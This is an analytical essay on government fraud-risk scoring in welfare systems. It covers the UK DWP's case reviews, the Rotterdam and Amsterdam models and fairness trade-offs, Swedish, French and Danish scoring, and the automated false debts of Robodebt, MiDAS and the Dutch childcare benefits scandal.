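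Most of the people reviewed had claimed correctly. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, which was below DWP's expectation. At that rate, a million reviews would include 800,000 people with correct claims.

That is about what DWP could expect from choosing claims at random, since it overpays 21% of all Universal Credit claims. The comparison is rough because the 21% is for a later year and may reflect a stricter check. The reviews may also find larger errors than random checks would. DWP could compare the two directly by checking a random control sample.

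Estimates of the savings vary. In its management information, DWP reports "expected" savings of over £1 billion by March 2025, but in a press release it describes the same sum as incorrect payments it had already stopped. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £581 million for the three years to March 2025. DWP's larger figure may include payments it expects to avoid in later years. Schofield told MPs that the reviews at first returned about £7 for every £1 spent, but he had to correct his evidence because this was only the return DWP had expected.

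These figures don't include what the reviews cost claimants. If 20% of a million claims were incorrect, the lower estimate is a saving of about £2,900 for each incorrect claim found. For each of those, four people with correct claims also went through a review. If each of them spent £50 worth of time gathering documents, the total would be £200, far less than the saving.

The balance is less favourable when DWP stops payments or a review makes someone ill. Stevens, in *Risky business*, describes claimants who went without benefits for months after a separate DWP team, the Risk Review Team, suspended their payments because of a high fraud risk. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the Targeted Case Review. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants and raises "significant questions" about whether DWP can keep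 the process fair as it expands. Interviews can reveal burdens that savings figures leave out, but 22 people are too few to show how common those burdens are.

### Repeated reviews and the new model

Some people go through more than one review. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. DWP had known about Jane's history of suicidal thoughts since 2018. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025, and she attempted suicide because of the distress it caused. DWP told her to repay nearly £2,000, but a complaints body found that DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges on her flat.

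DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It started another review of Jane less than three months after the previous one, apologised when she complained, and then restarted it in March 2026. That review ended on 20 May, and DWP opened another on 12 November, eight days too early. Jane says that when she phoned about it, a helpline worker told her she was "getting free money". DWP later apologised for her distress and told her she would face no further reviews.

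Jane's first review led to a demand for repayment, so her case isn't simply one of a correct claim. But it shows a problem with measuring burden by the share of people DWP reviews, because that measure would count her once however many reviews she faced. Where an agency checks people repeatedly, the formula should use the average number of checks per person instead of the selection rate. Later reviews may also be a greater burden than the first if each one makes a claimant more anxious.

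The AI model that DWP was testing in November 2026 could make this better or worse. IBTimes UK reported that researchers had warned it might disadvantage some claimants. But a more accurate model would spare many people a review. If 20% of reviews uncover an incorrect claim, DWP has to review 800,000 correct claims to find 200,000 incorrect ones. If the model raised that share to 40%, DWP would have to review 300,000 correct claims to find the same number.

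A model could choose the same people for review again and again. If income from a lodger raises a claimant's score, for example, it will probably raise it again the next time the model scores her claim, even if a reviewer has just confirmed that she declared the income correctly. DWP could reduce this risk by giving the model the results of earlier reviews and having its software block any new review within six months of the last one.

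## Training data and attempts to build a fairer model

A model that learns from the results of past checks also learns from how officials chose whom to check. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. In an average year, officials investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some people only had to send in bank statements, but investigators went into other people's homes, looked through their laundry and counted toothbrushes.

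Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through public records requests and analyzed it with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam had refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but it sent charts of the data, and the code behind them turned out to contain the individual records, without names. The reporters could therefore run thousands of real cases through the model.

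### What Rotterdam's model learned from

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, according to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Investigators had found that about half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients checked at random. The city gave honest mistakes and fraud the same label, so the model could not learn to tell them apart.

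Rotterdam had chosen some of the people in its training data at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through themed checks, such as a check of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Mixing these methods can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Imagine that 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. Officials check 1,000 men at random and find 200 violations. They check 1,000 women after tips, half of which are right, and find 500. A model trained on these cases will estimate that women are 2.5 times as likely to break the rules, even though the officials judged every case correctly. Rotterdam did not disclose how it had chosen each person, so nobody outside the city government knows which groups its model scored wrongly for this reason.

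Some groups barely appeared in the training data. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Even if those 52 were typical and half had broken a rule, the true share among young people could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Yet age was the model's most important input, and the youngest people got the highest scores.

Fifty-four of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' judgments of things like a person's attitude or appearance. The software recorded each comment field as a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if it was blank. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore affected the score exactly as praise would have.

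### Proxies for ethnicity

The inputs did not include ethnicity, but about 20 of them described a person's language or command of Dutch. Rotterdam's court of audit had warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. To measure the effect, the reporters made two copies of the data, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and scored both. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth of the original data. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch.

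This kind of test isolates the effect of one characteristic, which a simple comparison of groups can't do. For example, parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children to be in the riskiest tenth. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, 10.9% of people were above the cut-off, compared with 10% in the original data. Most of the difference between parents and others therefore came from related inputs, such as the length of a past relationship. With only gender changed, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. The effects also added up, so the model flagged a hypothetical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

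Deleting an input does not always remove the information it carries. Other fields in Rotterdam's data, such as those on meetings with the city, also showed whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement. Caseworkers commented less often on the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and in the reporters' tests, leaving the comment field blank slightly raised the score. The city changed its selection of inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

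The reporters did not have the investigations' outcomes, so they could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. They could only show that it gave these groups higher scores. Some of their hypothetical people were also unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

The evidence that the model was weak overall is stronger. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21% of cases, about 32% of the people the model flagged would have violations, and about 680 of every 1,000 people investigated would be wrongly flagged. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but a 50% gain is small for a system that sent investigators into people's homes.

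### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Caseworkers screened each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or make unannounced home visits. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to investigators, pick out more of the applications with real errors, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

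The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see which features raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

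Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Smart Check therefore had some of the same problems as Rotterdam's model, even though its features were fewer and more carefully chosen.

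The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

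Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports, which investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

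| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. To see how this can happen, let b be a group's base rate, the share of its applications that contain errors. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those that the model flags, and p its precision. Correct flags make up b × d of all applications, so wrongful flags make up b × d × (1 − p) ÷ p. Dividing by the share of correct applications, 1 − b, gives:

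false positive rate = d × (1 − p) ÷ p × b ÷ (1 − b)

If a model has 30% precision and detects 50% of errors in each of two groups, with base rates of 10% and 5%, its false positive rates are about 13% and 6%. An honest person in the first group is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. If the agency raised the second group's false positive rate to 13% and kept detection at 50%, precision in that group would fall to 17%. To equalize both precision and the false positive rate, the agency would have to let detection differ, for instance by catching 40% of errors in the first group and 84% in the second.

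A more accurate model can reduce the harm without making any other measure less equal, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it argues that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. If precision in the example doubled to 60% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 3.7% and 1.8%. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the model would flag far fewer honest people.

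The right fairness measure depends on what a flag does to people. A welfare investigation can delay payments and bring officials into someone's home, so the false positive rate fits best, because it measures an honest applicant's risk of being flagged. Precision also matters, since a difference between groups may mean that the agency accepts weaker evidence against one of them. If a model were instead used to find people missing out on benefits, the main concern would be the people it overlooked.

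Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which the city can calculate by checking only flagged applications. But this measure can understate the risk to honest people in a group whose applications contain many errors, because it divides the wrongful flags by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides them only by the people who should not have been flagged. The model's rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants by Amsterdam's measure, and 1.7 times by the false positive rate.

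The figures in the table imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. These rates look closer to those in the training data than to those in a normal group of applicants. If errors are rare, Amsterdam's measure and the false positive rate are almost equal.

Measured base rates are also doubtful, because they depend on whom officials checked and how they judged what they found. For example, when the model did not flag an application, Amsterdam relied on a caseworker's view of whether it deserved an investigation. Only a random control sample, judged by the same standard for everyone, could show whether the groups really differ. If they don't, the formula allows a model to treat them equally on every measure. An agency should rule out its own past checks as the cause of the difference in base rates before it attributes an unequal false positive rate to the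 mathematics.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the city gave some past cases more influence in training than others. A simple version of this method, called reweighting, works as follows:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
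| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones are worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so the model gains nothing from a feature that only helps it guess nationality. Amsterdam did not know whether past suspicion had caused the original difference or the groups really did differ. The weights correct an error in the first case but discard useful information in the second.

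In tests, reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not looked at parents. The reporters never saw individual records, because privacy law required the city to run their tests and return only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

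### Objections from claimants

Amsterdam presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But after three meetings its members still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they called on the city to end it. They argued that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

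The 3% figure is not decisive, since Smart Check also looked for honest errors and caseworkers were already screening every application. The council's stronger point was that applicants would bear the risk of the experiment while the benefits would go mostly to the city. A wrongful flag could delay money that an applicant needed for rent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal.

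Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole were treated fairly. The city would have struggled to test for this. In a pilot of 1,600 applications, a group that made up 5% of applicants would have 80 members, and if the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, the city would have only eight errors to study. De Zwart also objected to judging people by how others had behaved, and more data would not address that objection.

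The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. Members of the elected city council learned about it only in March 2023, after years of work and shortly before the pilot.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, matching the pattern caseworkers had shown. Women were 22% more likely than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants, to be wrongly flagged.

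A pilot of this size is weak evidence of a true reversal. For instance, if half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 22% difference would come from wrongly flagging about 98 women and 80 men. Women's true risk of being wrongly flagged could plausibly be from 8% lower than men's to 61% higher. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the range would be from 1% to 47% higher. The bias may have been partly due to chance, or the weights may have overcorrected for a difference that was smaller among new applicants than in the training data. But the pilot was also too small to rule out bias, and de Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say that it was not discriminating.

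The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and it was barely better, if at all, at picking out those worth investigating. Accounts differ on how direct this comparison was. MIT Technology Review reports that a caseworker also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

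Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. In training data where half of the cases are worth investigating, an accurate score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case is worth investigating. If only 7% of new applications were worth investigating and nothing else had changed, the same score would mean about a 9% chance. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer applications but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

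The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, though the city's analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed it.

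### Two readings of Amsterdam

De Zwart and the Participation Council think the result confirms that a city can't make fraud scoring fair through engineering. Amsterdam had tested for bias, consulted experts, chosen an explainable model and corrected its training data, but it still could not show that the model was fair. Each correction also seemed to create a new problem for another group, such as parents or women.

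Another interpretation is that Amsterdam's tests worked. The city found the bias in its first version before the model affected anyone, and its pilot showed that the second version was no better than caseworkers. Amsterdam then stopped after three months and about 1,600 applications, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for four years.

The second reading fits the evidence better, though it is slightly generous to the city. One small pilot of one model can't show that fair scoring is impossible, and a model can be more accurate and less biased than the people it replaces despite the conflict between measures. But the tests before the pilot had wrongly suggested that the city had solved the problem, so it found out otherwise by using the model on real applicants, who bore the consequences. The weak performance was a better reason to stop than the bias, which the pilot was too small to measure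 well. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, fairly criticized the decision by pointing out that the caseworkers' process has biases too.

Researchers can also test whether a fairer but equally accurate model exists. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training as few as seven small models and using them to estimate the best trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates that a larger model could achieve. If the model in use falls well short of that estimate, its owner could make it fairer without losing accuracy. The researchers developed the method with US employment law in mind and tested it only on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on welfare records.

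### Sweden, France and Denmark

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for time off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. But flags on people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often, so an agency that compared only precision would think the model was treating them leniently.

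No such conflict arose for women. Women who had made no mistake were more than 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men who had made none, and flags on women were also slightly less likely to be correct. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. The sample could miss a difference of up to about five percentage points, assuming that about a fifth of the claims contained errors and half of the claims came from women, but it does not suggest that women's errors explain the gap.

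The model would have passed the agency's own fairness test. A group failed the first step only if its share of the selected cases was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of the random sample, the model could have selected nearly four women for every man and still passed this step.

The agency's estimate of fraud was also uncertain. It found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of randomly chosen applications and counted an application as fraud if it had two or more such days, without investigating intent. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the incorrect applications counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, just over 6% would have.

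The agency stopped using the model in the summer of 2025, during an inquiry by IMY, the Swedish data protection authority. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to check whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers. The agency has not given up risk scoring altogether, and Försäkringskassan's 2026 *Plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga FUT inom sjukpenning* commits the agency to considering more risk profiles for sickness benefit, though these need not use machine learning.

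The model used by France's family benefits agency, CNAF, analyses data on more than 32 million people each month, and low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a household's score, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The lawyers' union belongs to a coalition that is challenging the model before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The model's target may partly explain these higher scores. CNAF's *Note explicative datamining* describes a search for households at risk of large overpayments, and people who depend on several income-related benefits have more payments that can go wrong.

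According to the CNAF ethics committee's minutes from October 2025, CNAF looks for overpayments because claimants and local offices eventually correct about 90% of underpayments themselves but only 40% of overpayments. The committee also noted that CNAF's old and new models both excluded gender and nationality. Excluding them prevents direct discrimination, but other features can carry similar information, as Rotterdam's language fields showed.

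CNAF started using the new model in January 2026 and published its source code. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group leading the case, welcomed this but said that an internal CNAF study from 2025 had recognised discriminatory effects. The group said in a later court filing that the study covered both models. The case was still pending in February 2026.

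In Denmark, the benefits agency Udbetaling Danmark uses a model called Really Single to look for people who claim a single person's supplement but may live with a partner. Its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements, which could count against families who live with grandparents, as many migrants do. Another model, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Scoring those ties is close to using national origin directly, and they are a much more obvious proxy for it than anything in Smart Check.

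Amnesty International studied these models until April 2024 and describes the work in GIJN's *How We Did It*. Danish authorities dispute some of Amnesty's findings. Amnesty could show how the models might discriminate but not how often they did, because the agency refused a joint test of its code and data and said it held no demographic data on the people it scored. The agency also overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so it can't later check whom its models selected.

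## How automated accusations created false debts

Rotterdam and Amsterdam used models to choose whom officials would investigate. Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, used software to decide whether people owed money or, in Michigan, had committed fraud, often before any official had looked at the case. Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used machine learning. The Dutch tax authority did use a machine-learning model in the childcare benefits scandal, but much of the harm came from a harsh repayment rule and investigations of whole groups of parents.

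### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS). The tax office had a separate record from employers, which often gave a single total for the whole year. From 2015 to 2019, DHS compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the steps:

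1. DHS took a recipient's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. It divided that total evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, it compared the average with the income the recipient had reported.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the recipient to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the recipient couldn't prove this, it demanded part of the benefit back.

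Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for that period.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---:|---:|
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| True income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

The tax office's total and her reports to DHS are both correct, but averaging spreads A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so DHS treats her as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would have reduced it by A$200 each fortnight, so DHS would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$2,600, even though she owed nothing. With the scheme's 10% penalty, it would demand A$2,860.

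Whether this happened to her would depend partly on the period her employer reported, because DHS often averaged income over that period. If the employer gave the exact dates of her job, DHS would attribute A$1,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the rest, and no debt would appear. But employers didn't have to be more precise than the financial year, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Software faults added further errors. For example, when DHS failed to match an employer's name in the two sets of records, it could count the same earnings twice.

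Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. But ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of official data by Professor Whiteford, who found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income while Robodebt was running. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year, like the woman in the example.

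Income averaging also conflicted with the purpose of the benefit. Australian law bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people get help in weeks when they earn little or nothing. Averaging assigns income from better weeks to those weeks, as if people had earned it then.

### Who had to prove what

DHS had matched its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information. DHS might claim a debt only after these checks.

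Under Robodebt, DHS could act on the tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Critics say this reversed the burden of proof, because the agency no longer had to show that someone owed money and the recipient had to disprove the debt.

The expected savings depended heavily on removing staff from the process. The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It forecast that they would save A$1.1 billion gross, or about A$1,270 per review. The Royal Commission doubted the reasoning behind such forecasts, because a discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment and the earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the money.

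The new burden was heavy because the scheme went back about five years, but DHS's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. DHS sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

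Answering the letter could be as harmful as ignoring it. DHS asked recipients to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. The woman in the example might truthfully confirm that she had earned A$13,000 that year. DHS would then average the figure and claim the debt. It did not warn recipients of this in the letter.

In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. DHS still expanded the scheme in September 2016, from a limited release with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week, as many people as staff had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

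In 2017, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that DHS could lawfully rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if someone had been given a chance to provide information and had not done so. The argument has some force, because recipients know more about their old jobs than an agency does, and dishonest claimants would not reply if that always ended the case.

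But a recipient's failure to reply doesn't show how much they earned in a particular fortnight, so it is a reason to keep asking. DHS had legal powers to get that information from employers and had used them before. The advice also cited no legislation or case law, and DSS's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The penalty was even harder to defend because it required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, which an average can't provide.

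### The cost of Robodebt and its two settlements

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the second settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

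These totals count unlawful debts, including those of some people who had been overpaid. When DHS recalculated certain debts without averaging, it found that people owed at least as much as it had collected. The 433,000 is therefore not the number of people who owed nothing.

The government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected. In 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made public documents supporting a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, provides up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administering the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs.

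People who paid more than they owed can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim caused them a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and has no limit on aggravated damages.

Beach writes of many documented cases in which a person's death was connected to a Robodebt. Someone close to a person who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and the claimant developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

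The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts DHS calculated from income details they supplied in response to a Robodebt letter. Their debts were not based on averaging, but they still had to explain earnings from years before. The settlement therefore compensates people for some of the harm from false debts, but not for the burden of being checked.

About 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That averages A$3,800 each before deductions. The largest deduction is A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, which in August went to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March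 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028.

If the government returned all the A$751 million it had recovered, those refunds and the two settlements would cost about A$1.41 billion. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### MiDAS and the step from mismatch to fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar averaging error with quarterly wages. Employers reported each worker's pay by quarter, while workers claimed benefits by week. The agency's MiDAS system spread the quarter's income over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them, according to the published court opinion *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* on vLex.

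For example, a man earns US$1,300 a week for six weeks, is laid off and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. His wages for the quarter are US$7,800. Spread over 13 weeks, they come to US$600 a week, so it looks as if he hid US$600 in each of the seven weeks he claimed benefits.

In Michigan, the kind of mismatch that led to a debt in Australia could lead to a finding of fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS automated the process. It flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case, issued a notice of fraud and started to collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. The system, which the court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", made its decisions with logic trees, in which each answer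 leads to a fixed next step.

Claimants received a fraud finding if they failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain answers to its multiple-choice questions, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Gilman reports that the design of the notices led people to admit to fraud by accident.

MiDAS treated an unanswered form as proof of dishonesty, which in effect put the burden on claimants to show they were honest. But an unanswered form is very weak evidence of the intent that fraud requires, since the claimant may never have received it or may have misunderstood the questions.

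The penalty for fraud was 400% of the overpayment, on top of repayment. Someone overpaid US$1,000 through an honest mistake would owe US$1,000, but would owe US$5,000 after a fraud finding. More than a thousand of the falsely accused declared bankruptcy, according to Gilman, who also describes people losing access to housing and jobs because of damaged credit records.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

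The best-known figure, 93%, is the share of examined cases in which the agency found no fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it when the agency had examined only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers had looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

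The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished a larger review the following summer. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which claimants received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First review, partial | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
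| Final review, decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The 85% reversal rate is a better estimate than 93% of the error rate for all decisions the computer made alone. If the final total includes the first batch, reviewers reversed only about 74% of the computer's other decisions. Across all cases, whether or not the computer decided alone, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70%.

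The agency referred only some cases to investigators, and these may already have differed from the rest, so the lower rate in the third row doesn't prove that investigators prevented errors. Even when a human took part, the agency later reversed the finding in 44% of cases.

A reversed fraud finding also doesn't mean that the claim was correct. In most of the reversals, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so a fraud penalty was not justified. MiDAS was right about fraud in roughly 15% of the cases it decided alone, but the share of people who had been overpaid was higher.

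It is less clear how much of the damage came from averaging. Partway through the final review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covered 14,454 cases that had involved staff. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72% of those reversals it had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. It later said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid, which seems to conflict with the 72% figure. Both can be true if averaging gave the wrong amount or the wrong weeks for people who had also received some money by mistake. The later statement also covers the computer's decisions, where the reasons may have differed.

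The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a legal agreement to keep the change. After the final review, the agency began refunding more than US$20.8 million, or only about US$470 per reversed case, presumably because many people had not yet paid and others still owed the original overpayment. In 2022, the state also agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

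### Three causes in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare costs, and settles the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. During the 2010s, the authority demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it wrongly treated as fraudsters. A recovery rule, group investigations and a risk model all contributed, but the evidence links each to a different part of the harm.

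The recovery rule determined how much parents had to repay. For years, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. For example, a mother with €10,000 in childcare costs might have received €9,000 in benefit and had to pay the other €1,000 herself. If she could prove only €800 of her share, she had to repay the full €9,000. She would have repaid €180 if the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove.

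This rule determined the size of the debts. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the authority's reading of the law until October 2019. A family could therefore face ruin after a check that had correctly found a small error, and an auditor who looked only at precision would have counted that case as a success.

The group investigations explain why the authority suspected many parents who had done nothing wrong. A team set up in 2013 looked for childcare agencies and other intermediaries that might be helping parents cheat. In a case known as CAF 11, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. It needed only a list of the agency's clients to do this, not a risk score. If a fifth of an agency's 300 clients had cheated, stopping everyone's benefits would still have punished 240 honest families. A government advisory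 committee led by Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2019 that the authority had treated the CAF 11 parents with institutional bias.

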